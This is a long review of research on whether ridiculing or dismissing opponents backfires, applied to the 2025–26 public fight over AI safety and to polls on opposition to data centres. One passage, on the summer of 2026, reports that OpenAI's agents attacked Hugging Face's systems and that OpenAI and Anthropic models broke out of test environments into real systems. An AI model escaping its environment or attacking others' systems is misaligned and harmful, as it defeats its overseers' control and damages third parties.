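- A ridiculing reply attacked the same errors but concentrated on mocking people who believe such things, including those who think lizard people rule the world.
- An empathetic reply asked listeners to feel for the people whom conspiracy theories accuse, comparing Jews with the persecuted early Christians.
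- A control group heard a weather forecast.

Rational argument and ridicule each lowered belief by roughly three points on a scale from 8 to 88, while empathy and the weather forecast made no significant difference. When final scores were compared with the weather group's, the effect size was 0.27 for argument and 0.20 for ridicule, and the result for ridicule narrowly missed statistical significance. The four groups ended up almost the same size, between 172 and 186 people, so ridicule probably didn't drive away many believers and leave only the people who enjoyed it.

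Orosz and colleagues suggest that listeners wanted to distance themselves from people who looked foolish, which resembles the argument that ridicule enforces a norm. Their result is a counterexample to the claim that contempt always backfires, but it doesn't show that contempt works better than argument. The ridiculing recording also pointed out errors of logic, so part of its effect may have come from its reasoning, and the purely rational reply did at least as well.

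The empathy recording's failure also doesn't mean that respecting opponents fails, because the recording asked for sympathy with the people the theories accused, not with those who believed them. Nobody in the experiment heard a reply that treated the believers with respect.

Ridicule may work better on beliefs people have only just heard than on positions they have defended for years. Conspiracy theories are also easier to mock than objections to a wind farm, which may contain no errors for a joke to expose. Residents may object, for example, that turbines will spoil their view.

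Labelling an idea a conspiracy theory has produced weaker results. *The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories* (O'Mahony, Brassil and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 25 studies with 7,179 participants. Three comparisons tested the label, and none found a significant change in belief in either direction. Most other methods failed too, but those that taught critical thinking did best. In one study, a course on pseudoscience reduced students' conspiracy beliefs by d = 1.07, several times the effect of ridicule in the Hungarian experiment.

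Labelling an idea is milder than labelling a person, though. To find out what "NIMBY" or "anti-vaxxer" does, researchers would have to give people the same argument with and without the word and measure how those it describes react, which none of these experiments did.

### The backfire effect

People sometimes claim that correcting opponents always strengthens their opposition, an outcome researchers call the backfire effect. The idea became well known after the American political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported in 2010 that some conservatives believed more firmly that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction after reading a correction.

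ASU News (2019) reports a similar result for GM food. Researchers showed people a polite message, like those of American regulators, saying that independent scientists had found GM food as safe as conventionally bred food. People who already favoured GM food did not change their views, and mild opponents became more accepting, but strong opponents became more opposed. Strong opponents can evidently harden their views without being insulted.

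Later research suggests that corrections rarely backfire. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter described five experiments in which more than 10,000 people read corrections on 52 political issues. They chose issues on which they expected people to resist correction, but no correction reliably backfired. On average, people moved at least a little towards the facts.

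However, changing a belief doesn't always change a decision. In 2014 Nyhan, Reifler and colleagues reported that information from American health authorities persuaded parents that the measles vaccine doesn't cause autism. But the parents who had been least favourable to vaccines became less willing to vaccinate a future child. They accepted the correction but presumably fell back on other objections. A correction may therefore backfire among the small group that matters most to a vaccination campaign, even when it doesn't backfire on average.

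The rarity of the backfire effect weakens one argument against dismissive framing, but Wood and Porter tested factual corrections, not insults. Their results suggest that an engineer can safely correct a false claim about radiation, but they don't show what happens if the engineer also insults the person who made it.

One experiment varied how forcefully a correct message addressed reluctant people. *Moral obligation, autonomous motivation and vaccine hesitancy* (2024) reports that 429 participants read messages promoting vaccination. Some messages used controlling language, while others stressed people's freedom to choose. Some emphasised a moral duty to others, while others emphasised protecting oneself. Controlling and moralising messages provoked more reactance (irritation at being pressured) and seemed less legitimate than the alternatives. Plain information provoked the least reactance,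 and no message measurably changed people's intentions to get vaccinated.

### Humility as an alternative

A speaker can also treat opposition as a view that a sensible person might hold. The British environmentalist Mark Lynas campaigned against GM crops before becoming an advocate for them. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, a research centre in Pennsylvania, tested videos of a talk in which Lynas explained his change of mind. People who saw this explanation became more favourable to GM food than people who saw him simply argue for it.

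*Conversion Messages and Attitude Change*, the paper on the experiment, found that Lynas's story worked because people thought its arguments were stronger, not because admitting a mistake in public made him seem more credible. An account of how someone gave up an objection has to say what the objection was and why it no longer seemed convincing. Few company spokespeople have such a story, but they could still explain which objections led them to change a product.

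In 2024, Koetke and colleagues reported five studies with 2,034 people. In several, participants read about a scientist who was either willing or unwilling to admit the limits of their knowledge. They trusted the humble scientist more and were more inclined to believe the research. Since the studies compared humble scientists with arrogant ones, participants may partly have been penalizing arrogance rather than rewarding humility.

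In the mobile phone experiments, disclosing scientific uncertainty raised people's concern and did not increase their trust. This seems to contradict Koetke's result, but participants in those experiments learned that scientists were unsure about a danger to them, whereas Koetke's participants learned about a scientist's character. Someone may well trust a scientist who says "I could be wrong" and still worry more about the phone mast.

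### What the experiments leave out

Nearly all the participants received a single message from a stranger, so the results don't show the effect of years of repeated messages. The experiment on the doctor's letter suggests that the relationship matters, but a short description of a doctor is a poor substitute for one's own doctor. Patients may forgive an angry remark from a doctor who has earned their goodwill over the years.

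The parents in Yuan's vaccine experiment spent about ten minutes on the survey, and Orosz and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only short-term effects. The effect of an insult might fade by the next day, or people might remember the insult after they forget the argument. Nobody followed participants long enough to see whether they joined a protest, refused a vaccine or stopped buying a product.

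Few participants were committed opponents, apart from the strong opponents in the GM safety experiment, so the research is better evidence of how messages affect supporters and bystanders than of whether they harden opponents' views. Averages can also hide effects on the few people who might organise a campaign. For example, if an insult slightly reduced opposition among a thousand casual readers but persuaded ten of them to found a protest group, the average would show only the fall in opposition.

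The speakers were scientists, doctors, bloggers and anonymous commenters, never companies with something to sell. This makes it hard to predict how much contempt would harm an industry, because the theories conflict. According to expectancy violation theory, an insult does less damage when people expected nothing better, so it might do little harm to a company with a bad reputation. But Ashforth and Gibbs's argument about legitimacy implies that contempt does most harm to a company people already doubt. An experiment could test this by attributing the same insult to a trusted company and a distrusted one.

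## How AI developers, officials, safety advocates and sceptics describe one another

In the dispute over AI, company heads and a president have both made dismissive remarks and been the targets of them. Nuclear companies and Monsanto assured people that their products were safe, while the warnings came from outsiders. Some of the loudest warnings about AI come from the people who build it, so rival companies also accuse one another of bad faith.

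The critics disagree among themselves too. AI safety advocates, whom opponents call "doomers", warn that advanced AI could cause severe harm, including human extinction, and want safeguards. AI sceptics doubt the claims made for AI, or reject its present uses because of jobs, cost, quality or fairness. Sceptics who think AI is overrated tend to have little patience with people who think it may cause human extinction.

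### Baptists, bootleggers and a cult

Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, supplied much of the vocabulary in 2023. In a June essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, he called the fear of AI a moral panic and divided people who wanted regulation into "Baptists" and "bootleggers". The terms come from Prohibition, which Baptists sincerely supported and bootleggers profited from. His bootleggers were executives who hoped that regulation would protect them from competitors. He also wrote that concern about AI risk had "developed into a cult". Together, these charges portray nearly all advocates of regulation as either insincere or misguided.

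Andreessen also answered the objection, arguing that AI is mathematics and code that people build and control, so it makes no sense to imagine it deciding to kill anyone. But in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October 2023, he described a "mass demoralization campaign" against technology and listed "existential risk" and "tech ethics" among its names. This grouped safety advocates with many of the sceptics who disagree with them, as one hostile movement.

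Officials later made similar charges. GPT-5, a model from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disappointed many users in August 2025. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's AI adviser, then said "the Doomer narratives were wrong", according to Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, said the idea that machines would soon match people at everything had been "effectively proven wrong".

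Apart from the word "doomer", these are claims about evidence that safety advocates could answer. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said the case for safeguards "isn't about imminence". The officials' claims also look weaker now. Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI has been advancing drastically faster since the summer of 2026, partly because AI now helps to build its successors.

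Late in 2025 the journalist behind Obsolete interviewed 20 people who study or advocate AI safety. Most expected dangerous systems to arrive slightly later than they had previously thought, but all the talk of their defeat had not weakened their commitment. One would expect committed opponents to hold firm whether contempt backfires or has no effect. One of them, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, called Sacks's and Krishnan's posts "deranged and/or dishonest", so he too attributed his opponents' posts to irrationality or bad faith.

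In October 2025 the argument shifted from forecasts to motives. Zeff (2025), in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, reported that Sacks and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, alleged that some advocates were secretly serving themselves or billionaires. Sacks accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it was frightening people to get rules that would hamper smaller rivals. Kwon was defending the subpoenas OpenAI had sent to nonprofit critics during a lawsuit with its co-founder Elon Musk. Safety groups told Zeff that the allegations were meant to intimidate critics. Joshua Achiam, who worked on OpenAI's mission, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

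### Denial, cynicism and hype

Sacks was replying to an essay that also dismissed people who disagreed. In it, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light and finds real creatures. Clark wrote that many people "desperately want to believe" that the creatures are only a pile of clothes on a chair. He attributed their disagreement to wishful thinking, although someone can examine the same systems and conclude that they are less capable or less dangerous than Clark believes.

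Executives have been ruder about unimpressed customers. In November 2025, after Windows users complained about unwanted AI features, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's consumer AI business, marvelled on X that there were "so many cynics". He couldn't understand how anyone could find a fluent conversation with a computer underwhelming, but this did not address the complaints of users who wanted Windows to work better.

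Others say that critics have been misled. *How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that people greatly overestimate the environmental harm of data centres. It also faults businesses that hired too many people and then blamed layoffs on AI. Both points answer objections, and the article concedes that job losses are a real problem. Its comparison with nuclear power is weaker, because it says oil companies stifled construction by spreading fear of nuclear energy for years but leaves out slowing demand and rising costs.

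Safety advocates sometimes underrate the wider public too. In April 2026 a 20-year-old man threw a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and many people commenting on social media seemed to enjoy the news. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* warned advocates against treating such comments as "nihilistic noise", because the frustration behind them was legitimate and more widespread than advocates seemed to realise. Others blamed the attack on "doomers". The suspect had written a manifesto about extinction, but Nolan's *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise* (2026) pointed out that a milder and much broader hostility to AI had been building for years over jobs, the environment and psychological harm.

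Many sceptics call the warnings of catastrophe a sales technique. Kayser-Bril (2026) makes this argument most fully in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group. Tobacco companies defended themselves by casting doubt on evidence of harm, but Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies talk about future harm to distract politicians from present harm such as discrimination and deepfakes. In March 2023 Musk and other executives signed a call to pause work on new language models, but none of them paused. That September the president of the European Commission repeated the warning about extinction and praised voluntary rules that AI companies had designed. A few months later she pushed for weaker provisions in the EU's AI Act.

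Kayser-Bril shows that companies could benefit from the warnings, but not that they issued them for that purpose, and he doubts that there was any secret agreement. A profit motive also doesn't explain warnings from people with nothing to sell, such as Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers. A warning that is useful to a company may still be true.

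### A resignation seen by 100 million people

Incidents in the summer of 2026 had already alarmed people who follow AI. In July, a group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked the computer systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real systems.

On Tuesday 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (superintelligence is AI far more capable than any person). He said he had spent three years doing research at the two companies, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). He also denied that his warning was a "marketing stunt", a charge he expected from sceptics.

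More than 100 million people saw Coxon's posts overnight. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* called him a "low-level" employee of only four months, and noted that better-known people, including Amodei, had issued similar warnings for years. But Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI behave as intended, replied that Coxon was correct, and put the chance of AI killing humanity within a decade at over 10%. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger also said Anthropic had no plan yet. It would be odd for a company to have a senior employee say this as marketing.

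Politicians in both parties reacted within a day. Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, promised a bill to pause AI development. The Republican senator Ted Cruz, who usually emphasises beating China in AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening".

In his essay, published on Saturday 12 September, Amodei asked companies to improve AI more slowly, though not to halt. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, common standards among companies in democratic countries, and negotiations with authoritarian governments. Altman agreed, writing that competitive pressure could not justify recklessness, and Musk also responded favourably.

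Amodei said Anthropic's earlier warnings had led people to accuse it of "hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture". The charges of hype and doomerism are hard to reconcile, because an executive who exaggerates a danger to impress investors doesn't sincerely overestimate it, as a doomer does.

### The hoax and the psyop

Sacks and his co-hosts on the technology podcast All-In had already suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" (psychological operation) connected to the coming elections and competition from open-source AI. Basu (2026) reported in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Sacks also spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials.

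On Monday 14 September President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX" and described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, in posts reported by ABC News in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The same day he phoned Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, while Huang was on stage at the podcast's conference, and Trump told the audience that robots would not be taking over.

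Trump did include an argument, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. The question undermines Sacks's charge of regulatory capture, since a company can't be seeking both its own ruin and an unfair advantage from the same regulation.

Three days later a sceptic, Karpf (2026), offered a better answer in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. He granted that Amodei was sincere but argued that each proposal would help Anthropic, which already did much of the testing it wanted the government to require of everyone. Karpf also asked who would pay the outside evaluators. If they earned much less than the staff they worked beside, they would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic, and if the AI companies' investors matched the salaries, they would not be independent. He wrote that bank supervision works because governments impose it. Karpf's criticism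 is harsh but not dismissive, because Anthropic could respond to each point by changing the proposal.

Trump's allies concentrated on identity, and mainly targeted effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to give money and time. The movement has funded much AI safety work. On 17 September, *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reported that the administration was presenting effective altruists as the enemy. A week later, *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) described a memo by a Trump political adviser that was circulating in the White House. The memo portrayed effective altruism as a fringe, cultish group that puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families", and named Amodei as one of the people who built it.

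Amodei denies being a member of the effective altruism movement, and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, has said she doesn't identify with the term. A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company was also contemptuous of the movement, telling Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were "crazy" and that what they said about AI safety was "bullshit". Forlini (2026) reports in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that critics of the campaign called it a distraction from growing public concern.

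Coxon's motives also came under attack. Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reported on 16 September that Sacks had suggested Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated". Smith (2026), in *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped*, an article on the conservative site RedState, said that a public relations firm had been involved, although Coxon had denied having outside help. If this is true, it is a reason to trust Coxon's account of himself less, but it has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous, and Hubinger had agreed with him under his own name.

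### Ten thousand tweets

The closest study of the campaign is *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 25 September 2026). Tyler Johnston is a party to the dispute, as he runs the Midas Project, a watchdog group that presses AI companies to keep their safety promises and that OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025. In January 2026, he argued in *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* that conservative influencers were taking part in a coordinated effort against limits on exporting AI chips to China.

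Johnston used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 tweets, and identified dozens of accounts promoting the case against safety advocates. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack and counted each one by day. These included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", arguing that existing liability law made new regulation unnecessary, and criticising METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and that Amodei had named as a possible outside evaluator. All nine had circulated before Coxon resigned, and each became much more frequent just afterwards.

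Many of the busiest accounts had links to the industry or the White House. They included Andreessen Horowitz, the All-In podcast and campaign groups opposed to regulation, such as Leading the Future, which Andreessen Horowitz helps to fund. Johnston concluded that the charge of running a paid influence campaign applied to the accusers as well as the people they accused. He conceded that well-funded groups were also pushing warnings about AI and deserved scepticism, and that some of the most frequent posters had no known ties to the industry. A few were left-wingers who thought fears about AI were hype.

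Because Johnston chose accounts that were already attacking safety advocates, his figures can't show how common such attacks were on Twitter as a whole. Posting about AI rose generally that fortnight, so attacks would have risen even without coordination. He did not report a matching count of insults from the safety side. Not all nine lines are dismissive. The argument about liability law is a policy position, and Karpf, who wants more regulation, also cited criticism of METR's independence.

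Johnston thought the effort was working in many ways, and his clearest evidence was that the White House had joined it. The evidence about bystanders is weaker. He cited Blue Rose Research polling suggesting that AI had gained more importance in the public's mind in one week than in the previous year, but this measures attention, and people can pay attention to a dispute without deciding that either side is right.

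### The midterm elections

In November 2026, Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, electricity bills blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that the AI industry's campaign groups had done poorly and the pro-safety groups well.

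Two months of name-calling may not explain this. Transformer also thought that AI had not decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and many candidates would have won in the Democratic wave whatever anyone had said about doomers. A campaign group can also look successful by backing likely winners. Voters' main complaints about AI concerned their wages, bills and children, whereas the memo and the tweets attacked a philanthropic movement that many voters had probably never heard of.

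Both sides of the contest received money from the AI industry, so each could call the other a front for an AI company. Leading the Future had money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and from Andreessen Horowitz, while Anthropic had given $20 million in February to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards.

The result is equally weak evidence that ridicule works. If the September attacks turned bystanders against safety advocates, the effect was too small to save the industry's campaign groups. Settling the question would require comparing voters who heard the attacks with similar voters who did not.

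The election did change what companies expect from Congress. Transformer wrote that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, although it would need Trump's signature. That month Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed principles for such laws. He also argued against seeing AI development as a roll of the dice with fixed odds of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and governments do.

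### Did the industry frighten people itself?

The economist Paul Krugman has a rival explanation, that the industry created the backlash by predicting disaster. Lichtenberg (2026) reported it in *Everyone agrees that you hate AI*, published in Fortune that June. Amodei had predicted that within five years AI might wipe out half of entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to 20%, and Altman had promoted similar visions. Krugman thinks they did this to dazzle investors and scare businesses into buying AI. He wrote that they realised "only belatedly" that people who were told to expect devastation would object to it. Employers and software companies then made people use AI whether they wanted it or not.

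The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It* similarly argues that such predictions suit conferences and funding rounds but ignore Americans' daily worries.

If this is right, calling the public misinformed is especially unconvincing. An office worker who expects to lose her job because of a prediction by the head of Anthropic got her information from the industry. Contempt would also matter less, since the forecast could frighten people who don't feel insulted. This would resemble the result of the Austrian experiments on mobile phone masts, in which even well-meant precautions made people more worried.

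Krugman's evidence on timing is mixed, however. By his own account, 71% of Americans thought in 2015 that technology companies had a positive effect on the country, but this goodwill had almost gone by 2022, before most people had heard of ChatGPT or Amodei. The forecasts may have worsened a distrust that earlier products, above all social media, had created. Krugman's claim about motive is also open to doubt, because Amodei has combined his forecasts with requests for regulation that investors might not welcome.

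Paul Kedrosky, a venture capitalist and fellow at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has another explanation for Americans' pessimism about AI. In a survey of 24,000 adults in 30 countries, people in nearly every other country viewed AI more favourably than Americans did. Kedrosky argues that if misinformation were the cause, attitudes would differ by education, politics and media use, but Americans are pessimistic across all these groups. He links their pessimism to how little support they get if they lose their jobs. Norway replaces about 67% of former wages, France 66% and Germany 60%, while Americans often lose their income and their health insurance together. On this view their fear is rational. A comparison between countries can't show whether he is right, because the United States differs from Norway in many other ways, but it gives companies a reason to ask what people stand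 to lose before calling them technophobes.

### Warnings from inside the industry

Some people in the industry worry about losing public support. At Davos in January 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that AI companies would "quickly lose even the social permission" to use scarce energy if AI did not improve things like health, education and public services. Social permission is close to the idea of legitimacy, mainly the pragmatic kind, since Nadella thought it depended on benefits and did not suggest that politeness would be enough.

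In April a pseudonymous poster called Roon, widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, complained that AI labs were "burning huge amounts of the commons on public trust" to score minor points against one another. Roon blamed their lobbyists, publicity and lawsuits. A company that persuades people its rival is lying about safety may also make them doubt its own assurances.

Axios reported that by September the laboratories were in "full panic" because they feared both parties would rush to slow or stop AI before the election. The laboratories had also found that almost anything they said made people suspicious. If they said today's AI would transform people's lives, many people compared this with their own experience and were unimpressed. People who were told that future AI would be far more powerful asked why the laboratories were racing to build it.

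The investor Mark Cuban came closest to saying that contempt would cost the industry money. In a June post reported by Lichtenberg, he wrote that data centres had become a proxy for hatred of AI and of the wealth it concentrates. He blamed an attitude that makes executives "think they are John Galt saving the world", referring to the hero of Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*, who believes that civilisation depends on people like himself. He warned that companies would fall far short of the computing capacity they needed unless they courted ordinary working people. He told them to stop explaining why AI is good for humanity, ask towns and artists what support they need, and then pay for it.

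## Surveys of why people distrust AI and oppose data centres

Mark Cuban advised AI companies to ask towns what support they needed. Others had already dismissed the opposition. President Trump accused communities that block data centres of choosing poverty, according to TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026). An August essay on the forum LessWrong, *The American People Really Hate Data Centers*, quotes a commentator who called the movement to ban them a "moral panic" and a "luxury belief", roughly an opinion people hold for show while ignoring its consequences. It also quotes the investor Paul Graham, who presumed that the Chinese government was funding the opposition.

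The essay's reply to Graham is that China has little reason to risk exposure by paying for a movement that doesn't need the money. Polls can't settle who funds a campaign, but they make the charges of ignorance and selfishness easier to test by showing what opponents know, how close they live to a data centre and what they expect to lose.

### Worry about AI

Americans grew worried about AI before most of these remarks were made. Since 2021 the Pew Research Center has asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. Its *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports the latest survey, which 3,488 adults answered in June 2026.

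| Year | All adults more concerned than excited | Under 30 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 31% | 43% |
| 2022 | 38% | 29% | 45% |
| 2023 | 52% | 42% | 61% |
| 2024 | 51% | 39% | 59% |
| 2025 | 50% | 47% | 56% |
| 2026 | 52% | 55% | 59% |

Nearly all of the overall rise in worry came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT and well before David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan joined the White House. The overall figure then hardly moved for three years, while the name-calling increased. Only adults under 30 kept getting more worried. The share of them who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs also rose, from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, and fear for their careers is a simpler explanation for their growing worry than contempt for critics.

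Gallup asks a different question, and its results changed more in the past year. In *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a survey with Bentley University, 39% of adults thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% in 2025 but about the same as the 40% in 2023. Among adults under 30, 47% thought so, up from 27% in 2024. Only 27% of all adults trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly.

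The AP-NORC Center, which the Associated Press runs with a research institute at the University of Chicago, conducted the first large poll after Trump called the danger from AI a hoax. It interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Overall, 64% said AI was developing too quickly, as did 54% of Republicans. A single poll can't show whether Trump's posts changed anyone's mind, but they had not persuaded most of his own party that AI's progress was nothing to worry about.

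People gave concrete reasons for their concerns about AI. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) spoke to a truck driver in Minnesota who could picture driverless lorries running up and down his motorway all day. A science teacher in Utah complained that the president was letting AI companies do whatever they wanted.

Distrust of the companies was also widespread. In a survey of 51,993 Americans that Anthropic (2026) commissioned in late 2025, 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. That was the lowest figure for any institution listed, compared with 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts. Yet respondents were not against AI in general, and 48% put curing diseases such as cancer among their top three hopes for it.

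### Do critics know less?

Tully and colleagues reported in 2025 that people who knew less about AI were more receptive to it, the opposite of what we would expect if ignorance caused the hostility. In *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, Inouzhe Valdes (2026) reanalysed one of their studies, in which participants reported how often they had used five kinds of AI tool. People who knew less used AI more overall, but the difference came from tools that don't work with text. For text tools, knowledge made no significant difference after he allowed for demographics (a coefficient of −0.09, against −0.38 for the other tools). The original finding therefore doesn't justify sceptics in calling AI users ignorant either.

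People with more formal education worry more about AI, at least about its effect on work. In Anthropic's survey, people with postgraduate degrees were nearly 10 percentage points more likely to worry about job losses than people who had not gone beyond high school. They may be right about the risk to their own jobs, since AI now does much of the kind of work they do. *Why (not) use AI?* (2025), a study of how people judge particular uses of AI, reports that participants who understood AI ethics better found the uses less acceptable.

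By contrast, people who use AI more tend to be less pessimistic about it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports on interviews with 1,320 adults in June and July. Among those who had not used AI in the past month, 54% expected its effect on the country to be negative, compared with 29% of the heaviest users. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for party, age, education, income and other differences. How much people had heard about AI made no difference once the researchers allowed for use.

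People who like a technology are also more likely to use it, so companies can't be sure this supports DuPont's advice about nuclear plants, that familiarity cures fear. If use alone won people over, opinion should have improved as AI spread, but Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that more people expect AI to harm society than to benefit it, even though about a quarter of adults now use chatbots daily. Gallup's respondents likewise rated themselves as more knowledgeable than in 2024, although such ratings are a poor measure of knowledge, as the research on extreme opponents of GM food found.

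The survey that fits the deficit model least well is *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), which put mostly the same questions to 10,980 American adults and 1,334 Anthropic employees in August 2026. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do but disagreed about the future. Among staff, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. More than half of staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

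Among both the public and Anthropic's staff, people who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in the two groups. If that link is causal, teaching the public to see AI as Anthropic's staff do would make people more afraid of unemployment. The staff could be wrong, since people who expect great things of AI are more likely to work for an AI company. But nobody can blame the public's fear of unemployment on a failure to understand what the people building AI know.

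### The rise of opposition to data centres

Opposition to data centres has grown much faster than worry about AI. Heatmap, a news organisation that covers energy and climate, has asked registered voters the same question four times, and NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026) reports the results. In August 2025, 43% favoured a data centre near them and 42% opposed one. Opposition rose to 51% in February 2026, 70% in May and about 75% in August.

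Other pollsters found different levels of opposition. Annenberg, which gave people the option of neither supporting nor opposing, found 49% opposed in the spring and 61% in the summer. The outlier is a survey of 6,872 voters by Milltown Partners, a consultancy that advises leading AI laboratories. According to Axios' *New Orleans hits pause on data centers amid AI backlash* (2026), 38% of its respondents would support a data centre near their home and 34% would oppose one. Sampling error can't explain a gap that large, so the wording or order of the questions presumably matters a great deal. Even in the Milltown survey, nearly half wanted a temporary ban on construction and only 16% opposed one.

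The ban counts against the charge of selfishness, because a NIMBY should be happy for other towns to have the data centres. Most opponents also don't live near a data centre, since only 8% of Americans do, according to Fortune's *Data center opposition goes national despite only 8 percent living near one* (2026). Living near an existing or planned one has little effect on people's views of data centres, according to an April Pew poll cited in Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026). Proximity is an imperfect test, though, for the same reasons as with wind turbines.

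### The Virginia experiment

To compare data centres with other unpopular facilities, researchers at the University of Virginia's National Security Institute randomly assigned each of 809 American adults to a data centre, a distribution warehouse, a nuclear power plant or a landfill site. They asked participants how they would feel if somebody built it within 10 miles of their home (Cole, 2026, *The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers*). Each participant saw only one facility, so they judged it on its own terms instead of ranking the four.

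People liked warehouses most and landfills least. Data centres came between nuclear plants and landfills. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* also found a data centre less popular than a nuclear plant, using parallel wording for the two questions.

Participants also rated how much each facility would benefit them, their neighbourhood, town and state, and the country. Data centres ranked lowest for benefits to the town but close to nuclear plants for benefits to the country. They were the only facility whose expected benefits grew steadily with distance from home. When participants wrote down their thoughts, a third of those considering a warehouse mentioned jobs, always favourably. Only 15% of those considering a data centre mentioned jobs, and a fifth of those who did doubted that the jobs would appear.

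This is the pattern behind ordinary NIMBY disputes, in which the neighbours bear the burden and the rest of the country benefits. It also fits an October poll, reported in *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026), in which Americans expected AI to produce economic growth but not jobs. The pattern doesn't show that opponents are selfish, because people who reject a data centre in their own town may think it a bad deal for any town. To identify NIMBYs in Wolsink's sense, the researchers would have had to offer some participants a data centre in a distant state and see whether they welcomed it.

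Participants also rated how opportunistic the companies behind each facility were, including whether they would break promises, bend facts or hurt the community to get ahead. They rated data centre developers the most opportunistic and warehouse builders the least. The institute concludes that distrust of developers, big technology companies and the federal government drives the opposition more than closeness to home does. This matters for the question of contempt because a company can't persuade people with facts if they expect it to distort them.

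Cole thinks people call the developers opportunistic because they bring so little to the town. It is equally possible that people who already distrust a developer discount its promises of jobs and tax revenue, and so expect fewer local benefits. Random assignment shows that people judge data centres and warehouses differently, but it can't show whether distrust or low expected benefits came first, because the researchers measured both in the same sitting. With about 200 people per facility, small differences between the four are also uncertain.

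### Bills and noise, or AI itself

The researcher Andy Masley reviewed the polls in August 2026 and reached a different conclusion. Tom's Hardware's *Polls reveal local utility hikes and noise drive US data center protests* quotes him as saying that people are reacting to "object-level local environmental and economic harms", and not mainly to AI, China or the power of technology companies. One of his arguments is that anyone who wanted to hurt a technology giant would do better to block an Amazon warehouse, yet hardly anyone objects to these warehouses, which are among the most popular buildings in America.

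The reasons people volunteer mostly support Masley. Half of the opponents in Gallup's April survey mentioned the resources that data centres consume, including 18% who mentioned water and 18% who mentioned energy. About one in five mentioned local quality of life, and a similar share mentioned costs such as higher bills. Concerns about AI accounted for most of the rest. Some complaints about bills are accurate. Grid operators have to expand their networks to supply data centres and usually charge all customers for the work, and some bills have risen by as much as 76%, according to Tom's Hardware.

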